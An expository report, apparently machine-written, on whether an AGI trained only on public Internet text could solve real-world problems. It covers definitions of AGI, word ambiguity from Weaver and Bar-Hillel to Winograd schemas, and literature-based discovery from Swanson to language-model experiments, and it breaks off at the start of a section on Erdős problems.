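# Could an AGI built only from Internet text solve real-world problems?

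## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT owe much of their ability to text from the Internet. The question is whether an AGI that learned only from such text could solve problems in the real world. Optimists point to how much people have written down, from repair manuals to case reports of rare diseases. Doubters reply that much human skill was never written down, that language is ambiguous, and that a system whose only experience is of words may not know what the words refer to.

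"AGI", "only from text" and "solve" can each mean several things, and some definitions settle the answer in advance, so the terms need defining before anyone can weigh those arguments.

### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to the AI researcher Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. It now has many definitions. Those listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, range from the standard in OpenAI's charter, which is doing most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, to "transformative AI", which changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In one large survey cited in the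 report, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, it draws on a psychological theory of human abilities and scores models on ten of them, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and several kinds of memory. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. In August 2026 the project's page still listed no later model, so these scores show what models could do a year or more ago.

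Under this definition, a system that knows only text cannot score above 72 out of 100, however well it reasons. Vision and hearing are two of the ten abilities and are worth 20 points together. Working memory is worth another ten, eight of them for holding sounds and images in mind. A system that can neither see nor hear loses at least these 28 points. A text-only AGI is therefore impossible by this standard, no matter how much knowledge the Internet holds.

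Other definitions leave the matter open. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" includes a "Competent" level, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes as performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system can reach generality in that scheme without physical interaction, though such interaction would make it more general. Burnell and colleagues include perception among their ten faculties, but they allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, and they expect each extra sense to help somewhat.

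With definitions this far apart, two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried this out on a single claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of six families of definition, only the one based on task performance certified the claim. Three did not, the economic family gave no verdict without evidence of machines replacing workers, and the last refuses yes-or-no verdicts altogether. He chose and scored the definitions alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is an illustration and not much of a measurement. But the disagreement is easy to find in the wild. Chen, Belkin and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level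 intelligence?*

Here AGI means a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, which is close to the "Competent" level. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to all such standards because people differ in schooling, culture and available tools, so "human" is not a fixed point of comparison. This is a fair objection to loose uses of "human-level", but naming the comparison group partly answers it. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, but most such adults could not repair a broken water pump. A pump mechanic could, and is the better comparison here because the question is about solving problems.

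### What "only from public text" leaves out

In this report, public text means natural-language writing that anyone can read on the Internet. This excludes photographs, diagrams and video, as well as recordings from sensors and robots, such as the force on a gripper as it closes around a cup. It also excludes private records, such as hospital files, company e-mail and a repair crew's log of its visits, and practice, meaning whatever a person learns by doing a job, getting it wrong and trying again.

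Text can describe all of these. Somebody has surely written that a worn bearing growls, and a system that learned from public text could repeat that sentence and use it in an argument, but its training would not have included the sound itself. How much that matters is one of the main points in dispute.

Computer code is a borderline case. People write it, publish it in enormous quantities and mix it with ordinary prose, as in programming tutorials. But it is not natural language, and a computer can run it to test whether it works. The taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues groups understanding code with understanding language under text input, but separates writing code from writing natural language under output. Code falls just outside this report's definition of public text, so results from a model trained on a lot of code are slightly less direct evidence about text alone.

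### How a model learns from text

Software cuts text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and a language model works on those rather than seeing the text as a person does. Pre-training repeats a single task, predicting the next token, over an enormous body of text.

Suppose the text contains the sentence "The pump lost its prime because the foot valve was leaking." (The foot valve is a one-way valve at the bottom of the pipe. When it leaks, water drains back into the well and the pump draws air.) The model gets everything up to "was" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Early in training it might give "leaking" a probability of 1 percent. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. For 1 percent the penalty is about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal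 numbers very slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. If the model gives "leaking" a probability of 40 percent after many such adjustments, the penalty has dropped to about 0.9.

Grammar helps the model by ruling out words such as "were" and "did", but it leaves thousands of candidates. To get from there to 40 percent, the model needs something that at least functions as knowledge about valves. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's GPT-3, notes that the exercise puts much more weight on large features of text such as grammar. A fact about foot valves affects only the few predictions that depend on it. Whether prediction on a large enough scale amounts to general intelligence is a separate, much-debated question.

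A base model is a model that has been pre-trained but not trained further, and it continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may write four more questions, because questions on the Internet often come in lists.

Developers therefore train the model further, for example with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The scores add information that was not in the original text.

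An agent is a model that acts in steps. It might search the web, run a program or send a message, and it gets the result of each step before choosing the next. Burnell and colleagues observe that today's systems commonly come with tools for such actions, and that separating the model from its tools is becoming impractical.

### Three questions in one

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a village water pump keeps failing. A mechanic replaces the seals, and two weeks later they fail again. Could a system that learned only from public text get the water running for good?

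The answer depends first on whether public text contains the needed knowledge, either stated outright or implied. The manufacturer's online manual, for example, states the order in which to take the pump apart and the part number of the seal. The diagnosis may only be implied. Suppose the manual mentions that sand wears out seals, and a geological survey mentions that wells in the district draw fine sand when people pump them hard. Neither document explains why this village's seals keep failing, but together they suggest that hard pumping draws in sand, which wears the seals out. They also suggest fitting a screen on the intake or pumping more slowly, instead of installing a third set of seals.

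The answer also depends on whether a learning procedure can extract that knowledge. A model can train on a public text and still fail to produce its content when needed. The link between manual and survey is even harder to extract, because no sentence states it and so next-token prediction never rewarded the model for stating it. The model can make the implied diagnosis only if it has learned to combine facts from different places.

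It also depends on whether the system can apply what it knows to a particular case. Nobody has written down whether there is sand in this pump's bucket, whether the last mechanic fitted the right seal or one that nearly fitted, or whether the water comes at the first stroke in the morning or the twentieth. A long wait would point to a leak that lets the pipe drain overnight, rather than to sand. The system can't learn these facts by reading more, because they came into being last week in one village.

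A system has to meet all three conditions to fix the pump, and evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others. An exam question, for instance, gives the system the details it needs, such as how the pump is behaving and what the water looks like. A high mark shows that the knowledge was available and that training extracted it, but not that the system could have found out those details itself, which is a large part of the work in the village.

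### Strict, middle and loose versions of the claim

The answer depends heavily on how much the system is allowed to do after it has learned from text, and people who argue about the question often assume different limits.

In the strict version, the system learns from text and then only answers. A villager types out the problem and gets a reply. "Solving" it can then only mean giving an answer that someone with a spanner could act on successfully. The reply might rank the likely causes sensibly and say what to check for each. But if the villager doesn't think to mention the grit in the bucket, the system cannot learn of it.

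The middle version adds practice on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as sums with known answers or programs that must pass tests. The system could also practise finding faults in a simulated pump. This breaks a literal reading of the condition that the system learned "only" from text, since the results of the checks are new information. The breach is mild, because the system still gets nothing from cameras, private records or human experts. This practice could plausibly improve the reasoning that connects the manual to the survey, but it would not reveal the state of the real pump.

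In the loose version, the system may also ask people questions, use instruments and run experiments. It could ask the villager to count the strokes before water arrives, or to leave a bucket standing overnight and look at the bottom. It could also suggest changing one part and waiting two weeks. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a system's internal abilities, such as reasoning and memory, from its interfaces to the digital world, the physical world and other people. In the loose version, the system's general knowledge still comes from text, but it can use these interfaces to learn the particulars of a problem.

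A system that searches outside sources and uses tools may no longer count as built only from text. Those who think it still counts can point out that human experts work the same way, as when an engineer who learned from books goes to look at the pump. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, compare a model that looks things up in external sources to a person consulting an expert, and a model's tools to a person's machines. Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on outside search a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness, in this case unreliable recall and the lack of any lasting memory of experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, but they concede that the result is odd, rather like deciding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

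If what matters is whether the village gets water, the loose version seems fair, since a mechanic would also be allowed to inspect the well. But it makes it harder to tell how much the system's reading contributed. If the system finds the fault with a pressure gauge and a villager's help, the reading may have contributed nearly everything or very little. Finding out would require comparing it with a system that had the same help but had read less.

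The versions are nested, so evidence about one can bear on the others. A system that can solve a problem under the strict rules could also solve it with more freedom. If it fails even when it can ask, measure and experiment, that counts against the middle and strict versions as well.

Another difficulty with the evidence is that most leading systems of 2026 are not text-only. Mumuni and Mumuni give GPT-3 and Google's BERT as examples of models that could handle only text, and both are old by the standards of the field. Burnell and colleagues mention image generation and perception by laser scanner among the things that AI systems can already do. GPT-4, as Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, scored none of the 28 points that depend on sight or sound, while GPT-5 scored 12. GPT-5's other 18 points of improvement were in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and a text-only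 system could in principle have gained them all. The scores don't show whether GPT-5 gained them from text alone or whether images, recordings and practice contributed.

The evidence about text alone is partly indirect, because current systems also learn from other sources. When one succeeds, something other than text may be partly responsible. If a system fails even with those sources, that is a fairly strong sign that text alone would not have been enough for a system of the same size and design. The successes of the old text-only models are easy to interpret, but their failures may only show that the models were small. A larger one might have done better on the same text.

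## Ambiguity as a barrier to machine reading, from 1949

A system that learns from public text has to handle ambiguity, because many words have two or more distinct meanings. In a pump manual, a "seal" is a ring that keeps water in, while in a guide to the Scottish coast it is an animal. Ambiguity first became a pressing problem in research on machine translation, because a program that translates English into French has to pick a meaning before it can pick a French word.

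### Weaver's widening slit

In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) proposed using context to resolve ambiguity. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent this memorandum to about two hundred acquaintances to interest them in translation by computer. Two years earlier he had suggested the idea to Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague.

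Someone reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means "rapid" or "motionless". Weaver argued that if the hole is widened to show enough words on either side, the reader can always decide. In the extreme case, he said, someone who has read the whole book knows what its middle word means, provided that the book is written well enough to communicate at all.

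Weaver expected the required N to depend on the subject, from zero in some mathematical articles to something larger in sociology. He also saw that a computer could not just look up every phrase in a giant dictionary. Even the 2,000-word vocabulary he had imagined in a letter to Wiener allows 8 billion sequences of three words (N = 1) and 32 quadrillion sequences of five (N = 2). He hoped that statistical studies of words and their contexts would lead to a shortcut. He thought that perfect translation was almost surely out of reach, but that translation with a small and predictable rate of error was possible.

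### The box in the pen

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) recalls that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958 the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, and he had come to think that many of them were pursuing an unattainable goal. He objected to the pursuit of fully automatic translation as good as an average qualified translator's, but not to rough drafts or to machine output corrected by a human editor.

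Bar-Hillel set out the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). It begins with a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." For simplicity, Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" had only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who reads English well picks the playpen without noticing the choice. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

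Bar-Hillel argued that more context doesn't help, even if the machine can take in a whole paragraph or a whole book. John's story contains nothing about size. Readers choose the playpen because they already know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Weaver's claim about the middle word of a book was therefore true only of the intelligent readers for whom people write books. Bar-Hillel accused him of extending it to machines, which had none of those readers' knowledge.

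Another of his examples shows why neighbouring words alone are not enough. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a method that only checks which words occur together will interpret "pen" as the writing tool in both sentences, which is wrong in the second.

Colleagues usually replied that someone should put the missing knowledge into the machine. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called this "utterly chimerical". Even a very thick encyclopedia would fall short, because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing each one. Bar-Hillel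 allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it do so in the same circumstances as a person.

Some researchers felt that most of the work was already done, and he answered them with arithmetic. A twenty-word Russian sentence in which most words have more than one possible English rendering can have a few tens of thousands of possible versions. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, 3⁴ = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 percent of the possibilities, but someone still has to choose among 81 sentences. He estimated that the methods of the time left at least five or six words open, which at three renderings each makes 243 or 729 versions. The leftover cases are also the hard ones, and he expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the rest.

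Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often sentences like the one about the pen occur. He was willing to assume that they are rare in certain scientific texts, with perhaps none on a page or even in a whole article. But he held that as long as they occur sometimes, a translation service that promises human quality must employ a human editor.

This last step is weaker than it looks. In the main survey, Bar-Hillel concedes that human translators also make mistakes and that he is comparing only averages. A machine that sometimes mistook the pen holding John's box for a fountain pen could still match the human average if it made fewer mistakes elsewhere. His warning about how machines fail holds up better today. If a program always prints one smooth translation and is right 95 percent of the time, readers may have few clues to which sentences are wrong. He preferred clumsy output that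 showed the editor every unresolved choice.

### Writing the encyclopedia by hand

Bar-Hillel thought that machine inference would have to use logic. *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) reconstructs his position and describes a further obstacle this created. Logical systems work on an artificial notation, so a person or program must first translate ordinary English into it. This requires choosing between the senses of words like "pen", which takes the same knowledge of the world that the logical system was supposed to supply.

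The most ambitious attempt to write the encyclopedia anyway was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. Its staff wrote everyday knowledge by hand, as statements in a formal language, and software drew conclusions from them. Such a system need not store endless facts about eight chairs, because it can derive them all from a few rules about numbers. It could also work out which kind of pen held John's box, given typical sizes for boxes, pens and playpens and a rule that things do not fit inside smaller things. Decades of work produced millions of statements. Cyc found some specialised uses, but it never gained the broad ability to read ordinary prose that Lenat had hoped for.

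Nirenburg, whose own group built translation systems around a hand-made model of the world, agreed that nobody could ever complete such a model but replied that an incomplete one is still useful. This is a fair answer to Bar-Hillel's dismissal, since a program that contains the sizes of household objects can place John's box correctly even if it contains nothing about whales. By 1996, a rival camp was trying to replace hand-written knowledge with statistics collected from large bodies of text. Nirenburg compared this approach to the best chess programs of the day, which contained little chess strategy and consistently beat the programs that AI researchers had built on expert knowledge. He thought statistical methods might also outperform knowledge-based ones in translation, though he expected the open-endedness of language to become an obstacle for them.

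### A test made of pronouns

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel had thought out of a machine's reach. In a typical question, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it is too large", and the program has to work out what "it" refers to, which is obviously the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern call such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example.

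Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that always picks the nearer noun gets one right and its twin wrong, so it averages 50 percent, the same as guessing. The rules also exclude pairs that word association could solve. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racing car that zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could answer without any information about which vehicle was overtaking the other. People score around 95 percent on schemas that follow the rules.

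The only competition took place in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58 percent on sixty pronoun problems. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. Language models pre-trained on large amounts of text later largely solved the test within a few months. Kocijan and colleagues recount that in May 2019 a system by Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) gathered 44,000 similar problems in *WinoGrande*, and their model, further trained on such problems, reached 90.1 percent that November.

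A language model can answer a schema without a hand-written rule about containers. The model assigns a probability to the sentence with "the trophy" in place of "it", and another with "the suitcase", and the more probable version is taken as the answer.

High scores did not settle what the models had learned. Despite the rules, 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. Kocijan and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped significantly when Elazar and others corrected for lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and answers that had leaked into the training text. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites tests from 2020 in which changing the tense or gender, or replacing a word with a synonym, was enough to disrupt the models' performance. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, concluded that success on Winograd schemas does not amount to common sense. Douglas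 Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 e-mail to one of them.

These doubts mostly concern models from before 2022, which were far weaker than today's, but leaked answers are still a problem. The schemas and the sentence about the pen have been on the public web for years. A current model that resolves them may be repeating an answer from its training text, so only newly written sentences are much of a test.

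### Why an efficient language is ambiguous

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that ambiguity makes language efficient. They were answering the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is poorly designed for preventing misunderstandings.

Their argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty. Let M be the meaning that a speaker intends, and let P(m) be the probability of each possible meaning m. Then

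H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

gives the uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that "pen", seen alone, is equally likely to mean a writing tool or a playpen. Its entropy is 1 bit. Suppose further that half of all uses come from stories about small children, where the word means a playpen 95 percent of the time, and the other half from offices, where it means a writing tool 95 percent of the time. In either setting the uncertainty is only about 0.29 bits. This average uncertainty, once the context C is known, has the symbol H(M|C). In general

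H(M|C) ≤ H(M).

On average, knowing the context never makes the meaning more uncertain, and it makes the meaning less uncertain whenever the context carries any information about it. A particular context can still increase the uncertainty. For example, a reader who sees "mouse" in an office e-mail is nearly sure that it means the device, but becomes less sure if the next line mentions a cat.

A speaker who can rely on context has to supply only the missing 0.29 bits, because anything more would repeat what the listener can already work out. The words of an efficient language therefore look ambiguous out of context. Piantadosi and colleagues add that ambiguity saves speakers effort. If two meanings rarely come up in the same situation, one short word can serve for both, as "run" does for a score in baseball and a tear in a stocking, so speakers don't need a longer one.

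This predicts that easy words should have more meanings than difficult ones. The three researchers checked dictionaries and word counts for English, German and Dutch, and found that short and common words have more meanings in all three. Words with typical sound patterns mostly do too, although English homophones trended slightly the other way. The effect of length was less consistent for single syllables, and in German it was the opposite of what was predicted.

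In a simulation from *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*, artificial agents that could take account of a shared context developed shorter, more ambiguous messages than agents that could not, and they communicated no worse. In *Language is only used for communication*, the linguist Peter Svenonius objects that the attack on Chomsky misses the point Chomsky was making, which concerns language as a biological capacity. The inequality holds whoever is right, because that dispute is about what language is for.

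The inequality does not refute Bar-Hillel either. Piantadosi and colleagues include both knowledge of the world and the surrounding conversation in C, and they assume that speaker and listener have similar models of the world and are equally good at using context. A 1960 translation program had only the surrounding words, so its C was much smaller, and the meaning of "pen" in John's story could remain almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

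How much the surrounding words help is an empirical question. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) hypothesized that ambiguous words tend to appear in contexts that make them easier to predict, and found a significant effect in five of six languages. Writers seem to supply some of the clues needed to resolve ambiguity, which is encouraging for Weaver's proposal and for any system that has only text.

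### Adding ambiguity to a model's training text

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) studied what happens to a language model when its training text becomes more ambiguous. To create an ambiguous word, they replaced two words that appear in very different contexts, such as "structure" and "marmalade", with one invented word, "structalade". To create a general word, they replaced two similar words, such as "mango" and "papaya", with "papango". A general word is underspecified, meaning it leaves open a detail that may matter, such as which fruit is meant.

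The researchers used two collections of simple text: cooking recipes, and short children's stories written by a language model. They made versions of each with 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 invented words, either all ambiguous or all general. In some versions, each invented word replaced every occurrence of the two original words. In others it replaced only half of them, so that "structalade" and "marmalade" both appeared, as synonyms do in real language. This gave 48 altered versions (6 × 2 × 2 × 2), plus the two unaltered collections. On each of these 50 datasets, the researchers trained a small model from scratch three times, using the design of OpenAI's GPT-2. They then measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in text outside its training set.

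Overall accuracy went up when the invented words completely replaced the originals. The gain was statistically significant from 20 invented words onward and appeared for both ambiguous and general words. When the originals remained in the text as synonyms, overall accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers could predict the changes almost perfectly from the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens alone. The lower this ratio, the better the models predicted.

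Better prediction need not mean better understanding. Prediction is easier when a model no longer has to choose between "mango" and "papaya". The way the invented words are split into tokens may also have helped. They are not in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the software cuts them into pieces, and once the first pieces of "structalade" are in place, the rest are easy to guess. Regneri and colleagues note that these pieces increased the total number of tokens, which by itself lowers the ratio.

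Accuracy was significantly lower, however, in batches of test text that contained an invented ambiguous word than in batches without one. Where the original words remained as synonyms, batches containing them had even lower accuracy. Batches with the invented general words showed no such loss, and when those words had fully replaced the originals, accuracy around them was higher than elsewhere. Because accuracy was measured over everything in a batch, these results show that text with ambiguous words is harder to predict, but not how often the models got the ambiguous word itself wrong.

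The researchers also looked inside the models trained with 50 invented words alongside their synonyms. When a sentence compared a structalade to "the other marmalade", activity in the model's middle layers moved towards the pattern for marmalade, so in some functional sense the model had picked a meaning. They found no comparable shift for "papango", even when the sentence later mentioned a mango. The model may leave open which fruit is meant as long as nothing later in the text depends on it, or mango and papaya may be too alike for the method to detect a shift.

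These results come from very small models, narrow collections of text and single-word ambiguity. The experiment did not test grammatical ambiguity or ambiguity that runs through a whole conversation, and it measured only next-token accuracy. The meanings of the invented ambiguous words were also easier to tell apart than those of most real ones, because the researchers deliberately paired words with little in common. The study shows that a model can learn from text full of ambiguous words with only a local loss of accuracy. It does not show how well a large model handles a sentence like John's, where the answer depends on a fact that the text leaves out. Regneri and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which larger models still fell short on especially difficult ambiguous stories.

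### Which of Bar-Hillel's premises survived

Bar-Hillel's account of reading has held up well. Neighbouring words settle a word's meaning only for a reader who already has relevant knowledge, and the proof by Piantadosi and colleagues also assumes this. He was also right that nobody would complete the universal encyclopedia, and that no list could contain everything a person can infer.

His mistake was to assume that the knowledge had to enter the machine as a list, together with hand-designed rules of inference. The models that scored above 90 percent on Winograd schemas had neither. Few people write that a toy box is larger than a fountain pen, but many write about toddlers and sheep in pens and about clerks signing letters with pens. Training on such sentences adjusts a model until it treats the two uses differently, even in new sentences. In effect, the models interpret an ambiguous word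 using much of what other people have published, as well as the nearby words that Weaver's mask would reveal. Weaver's hope for statistics was better founded than his argument that enough nearby words would settle the meaning of the middle one.

It is therefore very hard to defend the claim today that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" means a playpen. Only Bar-Hillel's case for a human editor still holds, because a fluent system will sometimes choose the wrong meaning and its prose will give no sign of the mistake. This is a reason to check the output, but it is weak evidence that a machine cannot learn from public text.

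Ambiguity is harder to resolve when the context that would settle it was never written down, as when a villager types "the seal has gone again" about a pump that has three seals.

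## Answers already implied by published text, from 1986

Several public documents can together imply an answer that none of them states. Diagnosing the village pump, for example, took both the manual and the geological survey. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called such answers "undiscovered public knowledge" in an article with that title. If there are many of them, a system trained on most published text could solve problems that no reader has solved, without any new observations.

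In Swanson's best-known pattern, one body of research links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has linked A to C because nobody has read both. *The enacted fate of undiscovered public knowledge* (Spasser, 1997) describes such literatures as logically related but "bibliographically noninteractive", which roughly means that their authors don't cite each other.

*The creation of new knowledge by information retrieval and classification* lists other forms. A published result may refute a hypothesis whose supporters have never seen it. Many weak pieces of evidence may also add up to a strong case. Suppose ten independent results are each twice as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Together they favour the hypothesis by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, but if they appeared in ten different journals, perhaps no one has seen more than two of them.

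### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes constrict until the skin turns white and numb. Swanson noticed that papers on these patients reported unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and narrowed vessels. Papers on fish oil, written by other people for other readers, reported that it thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and relaxed the vessels. So A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's, and B is any of these three features. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help the patients, which nobody had proposed in print.

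In a letter to an information science journal, Swanson later pointed to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, a controlled trial with 32 patients by Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College. Patients took either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers tried to provoke attacks with cold. Among patients with the primary form, which isn't caused by another disease, 5 of the 11 on fish oil no longer had attacks during the test after six or twelve weeks, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil. The fish-oil group also had higher blood pressure in their fingers when they put their hands in cold water. Patients whose symptoms came from another disease did not benefit.

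Swanson took the trial as support for his main claim, that unconnected literatures are a potential source of new knowledge. It does support this, because the hypothesis was worth testing and partly right. The trial is weak evidence for the treatment, though, because its comparison of attacks rests on six patients who improved. *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, from the health-care organisation PeaceHealth, still puts fish oil in its middle category, for treatments with contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

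In 1988 Swanson published a second case, with eleven indirect links between magnesium and migraine. Two trials from 1996 had conflicting results on whether magnesium supplements prevent attacks.

Swanson's cases show that published text contained hypotheses that people had missed, which is the first of the three conditions for fixing the pump. They don't show that a machine could have extracted those hypotheses, because Swanson did the reading himself, with the help of database searches.

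### Why most candidates are false

Researchers who tried to automate Swanson's method called their field literature-based discovery. A simple program starts from a disease C, collects every term B that papers link to it, and then collects every term A that other papers link to one of those Bs. If the disease has 100 B terms and each of those links to 100 A terms, the program returns 10,000 pairs of A and C, or somewhat fewer if several Bs lead to the same A.

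Most of these pairs will be worthless. A substance may affect B only in mice, or too weakly to matter. B may accompany the disease without causing it. If B is a term as broad as "blood", it connects nearly everything in medicine to nearly everything else.

Even a good filter can leave mostly false candidates. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 candidates are real, and that a program keeps 90 percent of the real ones and rejects 99 percent of the others. It would keep 9 real candidates and about 100 false ones, so about 11 of every 12 trials would test a treatment that does not work.

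Swanson's cases also suggest filtering possible connections by how many intermediate terms support them. Each of his cases had several, which is harder to explain by chance than a single link. But heavily studied substances such as aspirin are linked to a great many terms, so counting links favours whatever researchers already write about most.

### Materials predicted from abstracts

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan and colleagues (2019) gave the reading to a program. They trained it on about 3.3 million abstracts of scientific papers, mostly in materials science. The program, Word2vec, learns to predict which words appear near each other, and in doing so assigns each word a list of numbers, here 200 of them. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. For two words with lists u and v, the similarity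 is

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The researchers ranked materials by their similarity to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. Some materials ranked high even though no abstract had mentioned them alongside that word. Their names appeared near words for crystal structures or electrical properties that also appear near known thermoelectrics. These shared words link the materials to thermoelectricity, as B links A to C in Swanson's model.

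To test the method, the researchers trained it only on abstracts published before a given year and compared its top 50 predictions with later research, repeating this for many different years. On average, a predicted material was about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied one to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. In computer simulations, the top ten new candidates also had slightly better electrical properties, on average, than known thermoelectrics.

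A weakness of the historical test is that it counts a prediction as correct if scientists later studied the material, even if the material was no good. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, found that a program predicts future discoveries much better if it also considers which researchers work on what. A high score may therefore partly reflect what scientists were already likely to study. Some later projects passed candidates of this kind to laboratories run by AI agents, which can make and measure them.

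Word2vec is the clearest example here of learning from text alone, without images, practice with feedback or data from instruments. But it produced only a ranking, and people had to choose the property, run the simulations and decide what was worth making.

### Facts scattered through training text

A language model can answer in sentences, so researchers can ask it directly what its training text implied. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can infer a fact from hints in separate training documents (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024). They wanted to know whether deleting a dangerous fact from the training text would stop a model from working it out.

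In one experiment, researchers trained models further on short texts that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a number. One distance places the unknown city on a circle, and several distances leave only one possible place. Afterwards, the models could often say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models used the results of single tosses to infer that a coin was biased, and used examples of a mathematical function's inputs and outputs to work out the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but both were unreliable when the hidden fact was complicated.

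These experiments were easier than Swanson's problem because they had many training texts, all about the same unknown thing. A chain from A to B to C may have only one sentence for each link. Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested such chains in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by training models on invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but did well if they could write down the spouse's name first. A later version of the study found that models could sometimes skip this step if one of the two facts came from ordinary pre-training.

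A model that has stored both links therefore may not combine them. Current models usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which removes much of this difficulty once someone asks the right question. But nobody had asked about fish oil and Raynaud's, and a system that must be given that question leaves the hardest part of the discovery to a person.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also learned from people's ratings of their answers, so they were not base models. The hints that Treutlein and colleagues added were text only.

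### Erdős problems, old answers and new proofs

Mathematics is a stricter test of whether models can get new answers from existing text. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website.

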